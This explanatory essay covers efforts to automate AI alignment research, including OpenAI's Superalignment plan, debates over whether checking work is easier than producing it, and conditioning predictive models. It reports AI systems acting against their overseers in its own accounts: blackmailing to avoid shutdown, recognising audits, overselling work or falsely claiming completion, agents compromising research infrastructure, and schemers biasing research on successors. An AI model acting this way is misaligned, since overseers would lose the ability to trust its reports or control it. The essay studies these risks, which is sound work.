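# Using AI systems to automate alignment research: theoretical work and better feedback for empirical work

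## What alignment research is and what automating it means

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment research includes work on that problem and on finding out whether a given system is aligned, which is much of the difficulty. Alignment refers to a system's aims, not its competence or morals. An aligned system could try to do what its user asks but lack the ability to succeed, or it could run a large phishing attack for a scammer who wanted one (both examples are from Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*).

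Automating alignment research means giving some or all of this work to AI systems. This ranges from a coding assistant that writes the script for a researcher's experiment to an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that proposes, carries out and reports studies with little human direction.

Much of alignment research starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns to predict text. People then compare pairs of its answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores two points higher than B, for example, the predicted probability that a person will pick A is about 88%. The first model then writes many more answers, most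 of which no person reads. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model produces answers that people would probably rate highly. How closely these match what people wanted depends on how well they could judge the answers they did read.

### Experiments, proofs and concepts

Empirical alignment work trains, tests or inspects actual models. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Several models that had gone through heavy reinforcement learning would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers made some example data for the model to imitate, prompts for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for the reward model. They measured this kind of misbehaviour before and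 after the intervention, and in their tests it fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) onward.

Mathematical work proves statements about idealised agents. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan but does not know U, the plan's value to the person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off (value 0), or wait and let the person choose. If the person knows U and allows the plan only when U is positive, waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the expected value of the better of the other two options. Suppose the plan has a value of 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of −2, while waiting has an expected value of 6, because the person stops the plan when it is bad. A robot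 already certain of U gains nothing by waiting. Anyone with a little probability theory can check this result, but more algebra will not settle whether a trained language model resembles the robot in the theorem.

Conceptual work uses argument, often to decide what the other kinds of work should study. Defining scheming is one example. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, used a narrower definition in 2023, in which a schemer behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A model that secretly steers its users towards one company's products would meet the first definition but probably not the second. A model that cheats on a single coding test would not necessarily meet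 either. Experiments can't determine which definition to use, but the choice affects what an evaluator searches for and how much a positive finding should alarm anyone.

These types of work overlap. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, groups benchmark design with conceptual work, although in practice experimenters do it and often find it the hardest part of the experiment. That grouping seems right, because choosing a measure of honesty, for example, requires a view about what honesty in a model is.

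### Two ways AI could help

AI systems could do the theoretical work themselves, for example by proving theorems about idealised agents or arguing about what scheming is and which test would reveal it.

AI systems could also improve the feedback that empirical methods depend on. A person rating a three-thousand-line program will miss most of its faults. If a second model points out suspicious lines, the person gives better ratings and the reward model learns from them, so the procedure described above keeps working on tasks that would otherwise be too hard for people to judge. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight.

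This leaves out running experiments, the part that AI systems already do best. Cotton-Barratt sees little reason to speed it up, because the skills it needs overlap heavily with those of capabilities research (work on making models more able), so companies will build them anyway. He thinks that making experiments easy to run in large numbers raises the value of whatever complements them, above all a better account of which numbers to measure and aim for. Theory and feedback are both relevant to that account, and better coding agents don't automatically provide either.

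### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks explains why. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code that runs a specified experiment, has clear criteria for success: one can verify the result, and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether somebody has done it well. Tasks can also fall between the two.

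A task can be fuzzy, meaning it has no clear criteria for success, and still be easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses almost without error, so they can train a model on the task with confidence. Bowkis and colleagues worry only about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is also systematically flawed. Collecting more human ratings does not help with these tasks, because the ratings repeat the same flaws.

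The distinction matters because automation has so far helped much more with producing results than with checking them. A proof may take years to find, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a computer can check it line by line. So for crisp work, people can let an AI system produce many results and keep only those that pass. Even then, checking can become the slow step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (June 2026) reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code. Fuzzy work is harder to check. A reviewer who must decide whether a test of honesty would still be valid for a more capable model has to redo most of the author's thinking, and may make the same mistake.

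It is also hard to test whether a method of assisted judgement works. According to the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a fair test needs real-world tasks that are too difficult for people to judge unaided but have known answers to compare the judgements against. These requirements are hard to meet together, because real and difficult problems seldom have known answers. Leike reported in January 2026 that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after working on them for much of a year. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, which would leave their techniques with nothing to improve.

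### Why researchers measure alignment through proxies

Capabilities researchers can usually measure something close to what they want. For example, a company that wants a model to write better programs can run the programs it writes. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would take a harmful action if it had the power to do serious damage, but they cannot safely test this by giving it that power. They instead use alignment proxies, which are measurable substitutes for alignment, such as scores on honesty tests, signals from a model's internal activity, and results from experiments on weaker models or models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone must then judge how far these results apply to the original question, which is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

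Leike calls automated auditing the best measure of alignment that Anthropic has, but also very imperfect. An auditing agent receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A separate judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on this measure between May and November 2025. The later models might merely have learnt to recognise an audit, so Leike's team investigated. They found and removed a training dataset that caused much of Claude Opus 4.5's test recognition, and the finished model recognised tests less and misbehaved less. This is fair evidence that the improvement was not just test recognition, though the team estimated how much recognition matters with methods that read the model's internals, which are another proxy.

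Different proxies can also lead to different conclusions. In April 2026, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by Redwood Research's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt, described models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Greenblatt and Leike may both be right about what they looked at, since an audit that tempts a model into blackmail may not catch a sloppy experiment with a confident write-up. The sloppy experiment is arguably the more relevant fault in a system meant to do alignment research.

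### Why anyone wants to automate it

The usual argument for handing alignment research to AI systems, despite these concerns, is about the number of researchers and the speed of research. Transformer estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many by 2025. Most AI research effort goes to other problems, and AI systems now do a growing share of that work.

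Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* in September 2026. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work entirely without people in any measured area. The figure is self-reported and relies partly on Claude's own assessments. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news item on the method, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude study how people and AI systems carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree of automation.

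A partial outside check followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks. Its main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully retrace the reasoning. The doubling also concerns "well specified tasks" (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*), which are roughly the crisp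 tasks.

These figures do not establish that alignment research is falling behind, because it is getting faster too. By Leike's account, Claude already writes almost all of the research code, runs the standard evaluations and reads most of the transcripts. The worry that capabilities research will outrun alignment assumes that AI speeds up work with a clear score more than work without one, and that alignment depends more on work without one, so capabilities research would gain more from the same assistants. Leike's report on fuzzy tasks makes this plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety as an open question, and proposes metrics to find out. The nearest published number, which Raj reports, is Anthropic's statement that about 6% of its computing power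 for AI research and development went to safety work in one week of July 2026. Anthropic warns that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power, so the share is a poor guide to effort.

### The bootstrapping loop

Most plans for automation share a structure in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Bowkis and colleagues set it out for a sequence of agents of rising capability:

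1. Developers establish that an initial Agent 0 is not scheming.
2. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1.
3. From the results they compile an overall safety assessment, an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that will study Agent N+2.

People do a smaller share of the research with each new agent. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the existing agents will still be able to align the next one.

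The scheme is attractive because no human has to align a superintelligence directly. Leike argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. In 2022 he called this idea a minimum viable product for alignment. People could read and understand the model's work because it would be in their own field. If human researchers could in principle solve the rest of the problem, so could the model.

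The outcome then depends on the assessments. If each had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, ten in a row would all be right about 60% of the time. The true odds could be better, since later agents are more skilled. They could also be much worse, since an agent with a hidden objective might bias the research on its successor, and one bad assessment could then corrupt all the later ones. This is a reason to prefer the wide definition of scheming here, since a hidden aim of almost any kind could be enough to cause this. The loop can also stall because agents and humans find no way to align the next model, but then the developers know they have failed and can hold the model back. If the agents work in good faith but the assessment is still wrong, the developers get no such warning.

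## OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed the alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI system aligned well enough to help align its successors. He argued that his team had more ideas than researchers to pursue them. A company can't quickly hire many more alignment researchers, but it can buy more computers, and an alignment MVP would turn computing power into alignment research. Even a system no smarter than the best human experts would have an advantage over them, because it could work faster and try many things at once. Leike wondered what the best of 100 or a million alignment ideas from a future language model would look like.

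Leike's plan required much less than full alignment. The system could do useful work without internet access, and it would not have to reveal everything it knew as long as it sometimes said something helpful. In a longer defence that December, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike added that it would need no persistent memory or long-term goals, and that developers could even remove knowledge it had no use for. It could also be expensive to run, since it would not have to compete with other products.

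Leike saw the plan's overlap with capabilities research as its main drawback. Most of his team's daily work was ordinary machine learning, so a system that could do it might speed up capabilities more than alignment. He argued that companies would automate machine learning research anyway. He added that automation would make the two kinds of work interchangeable, so a company with inadequate alignment techniques could move chips to improving them. He thought asking for this would be easier than asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about.

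### Three pillars

OpenAI adopted the idea as its official approach in August 2022, in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The approach had three "pillars":

1. *Training AI systems using human feedback.* OpenAI already did this with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of a model 100 times larger that had only learned to predict text.
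2. *Training AI systems to assist human evaluation.* This is scalable oversight. In one experiment a model wrote critical comments on summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong.
3. *Training AI systems to do alignment research.* OpenAI knew of no solution that would work for systems of any capability and thought one would be very hard to find. It aimed for a system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people could.

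As the third pillar advanced, human researchers would spend less time producing research and more time reviewing the output of AI systems. OpenAI believed evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier" than producing it, particularly with help from the second pillar.

OpenAI also listed weaknesses in the plan. Using an AI assistant to help people evaluate could amplify any subtle biases in the assistant. The least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use if it isn't properly aligned, in which case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems.

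### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI gave the plan a team, a budget and a deadline. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that they would lead a team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". They would run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. They wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years, which included giving the machine learning community evidence that the problems were solved.

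The team planned to train the first automated researcher with AI-assisted feedback, and to study how training on tasks that people can judge carries over to tasks that they can't. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them. Because the team would already know these models were misaligned, this would test the people and tools doing the checking.

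OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over the four years. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), which also reported that most of his old team had moved to the new one. The promise did not cover computing power that OpenAI bought later, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company grew.

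The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. Leike wrote on X that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20%. Leike then joined Anthropic, where in 2026 researchers still cited the 2023 announcement when they tested AI agents on alignment failures.

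We can learn something from the team's collapse about how companies divide computing power, but very little about whether the plan could work, because nobody had got far enough to try it.

### Why checking might be easier

Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. He had given examples from several fields in his December 2022 essay. If he is right, people can supervise work that they could not have done themselves, or not as fast.

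Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that for a large class of problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but has no quick way to find one. Football fans can see who is winning, although almost none of them could play at that level. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Employers judge their staff's work in far less time than the staff spend doing it.

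Leike's most relevant example is academic research. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, and four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers as an experiment, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because NeurIPS rejects most papers and two committees would often agree by chance. If each accepted a random quarter of the papers, which is close to the conference's usual acceptance rate, they would agree 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time. The real committees' agreement rate was about two-fifths of the way from 62.5% to 100%. So the reviews contained real information, but not much. Two committees can also agree because they make the same mistake.

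Leike's essay also includes exceptions to the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given signature is yours. Nutritional supplements often lack the ingredients on the label because buyers would need a laboratory to find out. Alignment research on future systems seems closer to supplements than to smartphones, because a buyer can tell within a week whether a phone's battery lasts, but nobody can yet test a method for aligning superintelligence on a superintelligence.

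Leike also warned that work designed to mislead the evaluator may be much harder to check than honest work. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this would approve the code. Reviewers often check code by running it, but this isn't safe if they suspect the code was written to escape its test environment. Leike thought it might then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the flaw.

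### The ignorant client

The best-known objection to the plan is *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

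Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment research to an AI system will be like the client, not knowing what to ask for or which requests make sense. A more expert AI system does not help, because the main limit is the client's understanding.

He adds that such a client would probably not hire a real expert, because it takes some expertise to tell experts from confident amateurs. People training an AI make a similar choice when they reward some outputs over others, and they can't reliably reward expert alignment work if they can't tell it from inexpert work.

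The client wouldn't notice the failure either. Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model was trained to predict text, so it produces whatever would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone. Their boss then decides to trust the answer, and nobody notices that it had nothing to do with whether the plan would work. Wentworth expects real cases to be subtler, but he argues that the usual remedy of trying something and fixing what breaks requires somebody to notice what broke.

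He advises people to learn more about aligning systems smarter than themselves. Better software could prevent some mistakes, but its designers would have to know which mistakes to prevent. He still thinks partial knowledge helps, because a boss who had considered failures other than deception would be somewhat more likely to catch the error.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that if an AI output is powerful enough to save the world, humans cannot check it before using it. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises his and Wentworth's worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out", and illustrates it with a 2021 dispute. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, disagreed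 about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Both made reasonable points, and informed readers could not work out who was right. An AI system's arguments about alignment might leave its reviewers equally unsure.

### The replies

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022) that Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost any kind of practical research and development. Commenting on Leike's December essay, he agreed with its main points but did not count all of Leike's reasons for optimism as good news. He also found it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI systems before there was a serious risk of those systems seizing control.

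Christiano was more worried than Leike about how the checking would work. If reviewers reward AI systems for good results, a capable system might get the highest reward by taking over the sensors that record the results. Reviewers can avoid this by judging proposed actions before anyone carries them out, but they will then reject good actions whose benefits only the AI system can foresee. Christiano leaned towards judging actions in advance, and considered both problems small for the systems of the time.

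Leike's main reply is that the objection would also apply to human alignment research. If people couldn't recognise a good solution, a human who found one could not convince anyone else to use it, and every AI company would have to discover it independently. A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay similarly argued that if checking ideas were no easier than producing them, true ideas would have no advantage over false ones.

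The reply answers the extreme claim that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones at all. It is weaker against a moderate version of that claim, because a human colleague's errors are mostly accidents, while training a model on reviewers' approval rewards every error they miss. The model's remaining errors will therefore tend to be ones that reviewers can't see. A commenter on Leike's March 2022 post called this the main problem with the approach.

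Leike also had a more practical response. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model's answer and measure how often reviewers prefer the sound version. They can then find out which kinds of AI assistance help, so the client doesn't have to stay unaware of what it fails to notice. This is a good way to measure how well people catch flaws that somebody already knows how to plant, but it can't measure how well they catch flaws that nobody involved has thought of, like the one in Wentworth's example.

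Leike accepts that people should discard any AI work they can't rigorously evaluate, and Wentworth accepts that a better-informed client does better. They disagree about how much useful work would pass that evaluation.

### What the judge lets through

A small advantage in checking may not be enough. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 alignment proposals, of which ten are right, 50 are wrong but convincing, and 940 are obviously wrong. A judge who rejects only the obviously wrong proposals accepts the other 60, and only ten of those are right.

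In general, let p be the share of proposals that are right and c the share that are wrong but convincing. Let t be the fraction of right proposals that the judge accepts, and f the fraction of convincing wrong ones that it accepts. Then the share of accepted proposals that are right is pt / (pt + cf). In the example, t and f are both 1. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share right |
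|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Ten times as many proposals | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| A judge who rejects half of both kinds | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| A system that is right twice as often | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| A judge who catches half of the convincing errors | 10 | 25 | 29% |
| A judge who catches 49 of the 50 convincing errors | 10 | 1 | 91% |

More computing power produces more proposals, but on its own it doesn't improve the ratio of right proposals to wrong ones. Rejecting more of both at the same rate doesn't improve it either. The judge has to reject wrong proposals at a higher rate than right ones, and for nine in ten accepted proposals to be right, it has to catch nearly all of the convincing errors.

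Several independent checks could achieve this. If each caught half of the remaining convincing errors and never rejected a correct proposal, six in a row would leave fewer than one of the 50 on average, and about 93% of the accepted proposals would be correct. But if all six reviewers miss the same errors, as AI critics trained on similar data easily could, the last five add nothing. OpenAI's finding that critical comments helped people find 50% more flaws is encouraging, but people in that experiment already found some flaws unaided. The result doesn't show that comments would help where people would otherwise find none.

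An experiment is often the best independent check, because its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proposal was. This favours proposals that make predictions about existing models over those that only concern future ones. Training can also worsen the ratio. If developers reward the system for each accepted proposal, five-sixths of the rewards in the original example go to wrong proposals, and c will rise if being convincing is easier to learn than being right.

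A ratio as low as one in six would be excellent if people used the proposals as ideas to test, but alarming if they used them as reasons to deploy the next model.

### The research intern and the 2028 target

OpenAI returned to automated research in autumn 2025 with a broader goal. It wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were more cautious about the 2028 target, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026). They expected that by then AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research together with its human researchers.

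On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built its automated research intern. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged another case of misaligned behaviour a day before the announcement.

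By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. This figure measures running time, so it does not show that agents did three times as much useful research. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Those are largely the fuzzy tasks that Leike and Wentworth disagree about, so OpenAI's claim, even if accurate, does little to settle their disagreement.

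OpenAI wants the 2028 system to advance both deep learning and alignment, and it points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. But it published no separate figures for alignment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the agents' work was on alignment. In 2022 OpenAI hoped for a narrow system that would be easier to align than a general one. It is now building the general researcher and intends to use it for alignment as well. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on LessWrong, observes that an automated alignment researcher and AI that improves itself look technically very similar, and that OpenAI is not trying to avoid self-improvement.

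The 2026 figures also partly test Leike's argument that a company could easily move chips to alignment when it needed to. On August 7 OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its possible hacking abilities. In the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI could therefore move chips easily, but they mostly went to training and experiments on other models, and OpenAI did not say how much of that was alignment work.

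The isolation that Leike had counted on in 2022 has not lasted either. OpenAI's agents now help fix its research infrastructure, and on July 20 the company discovered that agents had compromised it. OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system and restored it with tighter restrictions.

Pachocki treats automated alignment research as urgent. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), published the same day as the intern claim, he wrote that OpenAI had prioritised it and self-improving AI over making its models better at mathematical research. He also reported that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. AI may therefore improve more slowly at the parts of alignment research that people find hardest to check. OpenAI checks how its models generalise mainly by reading their written reasoning, and its evaluations indicate that this method is becoming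 less reliable.

Pachocki concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that he also called for mandatory safety rules. The Superalignment team's original deadline was July 2027, eight months before the date by which OpenAI now hopes to have its automated researcher.

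## Conceptual theory from language models

Conceptual alignment research is hard to check, so it is hard to train a model to do it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to get such research from a language model without that training. A language model has already learnt to predict what people write, so if a prompt contains evidence that people have written excellent alignment research, the most likely continuation should be some of that research.

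### Prompting for a world with better research

The proposal needs a pure predictor, meaning a model that outputs whatever text is likely to come next and has no other aim. It would work like this:

1. Developers train a model to predict text from the internet. To predict well, the model needs some knowledge of the events behind the text and of how developers collect it. Hubinger and colleagues compare the collection process to a camera, because the model has access only to what passes through it.
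2. A user writes a prompt that would probably exist only if good alignment research did. It might be the start of a forum post from 2050, together with detailed reviews and signed endorsements from alignment researchers.
3. The model treats the prompt as something the camera recorded, and infers which states of the world would most probably have produced it.
4. The model predicts the rest of the post. To do this well, it also has to predict what the researchers discovered in the years before they wrote it.
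5. People read the result and decide what to use.

The wording of the prompt strongly affects what a language model writes about alignment. When given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what an article with that title would say. When the prompt instead presented the text as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, GPT-3.5 produced text announcing a full solution, but the published passage contains only generalities. A prompt can supply evidence that a text claims to solve the problem, or that reviewers praised it, but it can't make the solution correct.

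It is also unclear whether models predict the future at all. The team's best guess was that the models of the time mostly predicted text from an alternative present, not the future. One GPT-3.5 model often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, and it could classify an article as inauthentic when it was dated 2050 but authentic when it was dated 2100. The team suggested labelling all training text with its real date and web address, so that a user could prompt a model for a future page from a particular site.

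Hubinger and colleagues think a predictor could be safer than an agent mainly because prediction is a simple goal. An agent meant to satisfy human preferences has to learn what those preferences are, which is complicated even for a model that knows a lot about the world. Training might more easily produce a deceptive agent, which has a simpler long-term goal and behaves well only to get through training. But a knowledgeable model needs very little extra information to aim at predicting the next word, so a deceptive agent has less of an advantage in simplicity. Text prediction also rewards each prediction separately, so the model has no direct incentive to plan ahead.

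The model also has to learn which camera it is predicting. If its hypotheses cover every process that could have produced its data, they include simulations run by a future AI, and that AI could then influence its predictions. The team doubts that any prompt could fix this. The imagined researchers also don't exist, so nobody can compare the predicted work with what they would have written, which would make it hard to catch a deceptive model posing as a predictor.

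### Who would have written it

The team's main worry is that the model might predict alignment research written by an AI rather than a human. An exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. The same shift could happen with exceptionally strong alignment research.

Suppose the predictor forecasts that misaligned AIs will write 1% of future texts on alignment, and that half of those texts will be superb. Humans will write the rest, and 0.1% of theirs will be superb. Out of 100,000 texts, the AIs write 1,000, of which 500 are superb. Humans write 99,000, of which 99 are superb. A superb text therefore has a 500/599, or about 83%, chance of coming from a misaligned AI.

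Let a be the share of texts by misaligned AIs, s the fraction of those that are superb, and h the fraction of human texts that are superb. The probability that a misaligned AI wrote a given superb text is a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·h). Asking for better work usually raises this probability, because h falls faster than s as the standard rises.

A misaligned AI might publish alignment research to manipulate its readers, and even a rough imitation of that research could do harm. Hubinger and colleagues compare a model that predicts such research to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust this researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human abilities. The model could imitate a misaligned AI even if its training data contained no examples of one, as long as it treats such an AI as a possible explanation for the prompt.

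The problem also limits the method's usefulness, because predictions of the future are dangerous if that future is likely to contain misaligned AIs. Without a remedy, the method would be fairly safe only if such AIs were unlikely, so it would only help if things were going to go well anyway.

### The proposed remedies

A user could describe a world with fewer AI authors. The prompt might include news reports of a disaster that destroyed chip factories, or even of a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survived. If this reduced the misaligned AIs' share of texts from 1% to 0.01%, the chance that a given superb text came from one of them would fall from 83% to about 5%.

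But each unlikely event in the prompt makes it more plausible that a superintelligence already exists and has faked the evidence. Suppose the predictor initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to such an AI existing, and 1 in 10,000 to the events happening naturally. If the AI would certainly fake the events, then given the prompt, the probability that it did so is about 91%. The events therefore have to be more likely to happen naturally than a hidden AI is to exist, which gets harder to achieve as AI improves.

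Training only on older text would help, since a hidden superintelligence was less plausible in the past, but the model would lose a lot of useful data. Developers could instead remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any, but they would have to catch nearly all of it. Even then, a superintelligence could get people to write what it wanted.

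Users could also split the research into many short pieces, each of which needs only a mildly unlikely prompt. They couldn't safely paste one answer into the next prompt, because a year of research that appears overnight is itself suspicious. This rules out most methods that resemble iterated amplification, which builds answers to hard questions from a model's answers to easier ones. The risk also grows with the number of answers. If each answer had a 5% chance of coming from a misaligned AI, a batch of 20 would contain one such answer on average. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only machine-checkable proofs, but people don't know how to formally verify most of the outputs they would want.

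The remaining option is to set a lower standard. Suppose 10% of human texts and all of the misaligned AIs' texts meet it. A text that meets it then has only about a 9% chance of coming from a misaligned AI. The team accepts that conditioning can't safely produce work that no possible group of humans could do. They hope it could approach what a very capable group would achieve in, say, five years under perfect conditions. They also describe a more modest version, where a model predicts one researcher's work on a long run of their best days. This seems the most practical form of the proposal, because people can ask for it without describing a strange world, and colleagues already know how to review that researcher's work.

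Prediction can cause trouble even without a misaligned AI. A forecast that a share price will fall can make people sell, which makes the forecast true. A model that accounts for such effects might produce predictions that make the world easier to predict, whether or not this is good for people. The team thinks the safest prompts would describe worlds without any powerful AI, a stricter requirement than excluding only misaligned ones.

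### Whether today's models are still predictors

After training a model to predict text, AI companies train it further, which usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that the model is still a predictor after RLHF, and now predicts text that people would rate highly. They call this idea the RLHF conditioning hypothesis.

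A 2022 result by Korbak and colleagues supports the hypothesis in an ideal case, where training rewards good texts but penalises the model for departing from its original predictions. The probability of a text x then becomes proportional to p(x) · e^(r(x)/β), where p(x) is its original probability, r(x) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original predictions as the prior and the reward as evidence. If β is 1 and two texts were equally likely at first, a text whose reward is two points higher becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the texts with the highest reward.

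Real training doesn't fully match the ideal case. Models trained this way often end up giving only one kind of answer, even when others would score just as well. A model also needs some ability to plan in order to predict people who plan, and reinforcement learning could turn that ability towards getting rewards.

The predictor hypothesis probably fits today's models less well than it fitted GPT-3.5, because companies now also train models to complete long tasks as agents. Even if it is true, it is not very reassuring, because companies train their assistants to present themselves as AI systems. An assistant that is still a predictor may therefore be predicting what an AI would write, which Hubinger and colleagues wanted to avoid. A helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful could get the same ratings, so the ratings don't show which one the assistant is predicting.

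### Assistants for theorists

Other researchers want to use models to help people think instead of having them produce finished theory. Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus named one such approach in their 2023 post *Cyborgism*. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023) traces it to an earlier post in which janus described language models as "simulators" that can imitate other kinds of AI, such as agents and oracles.

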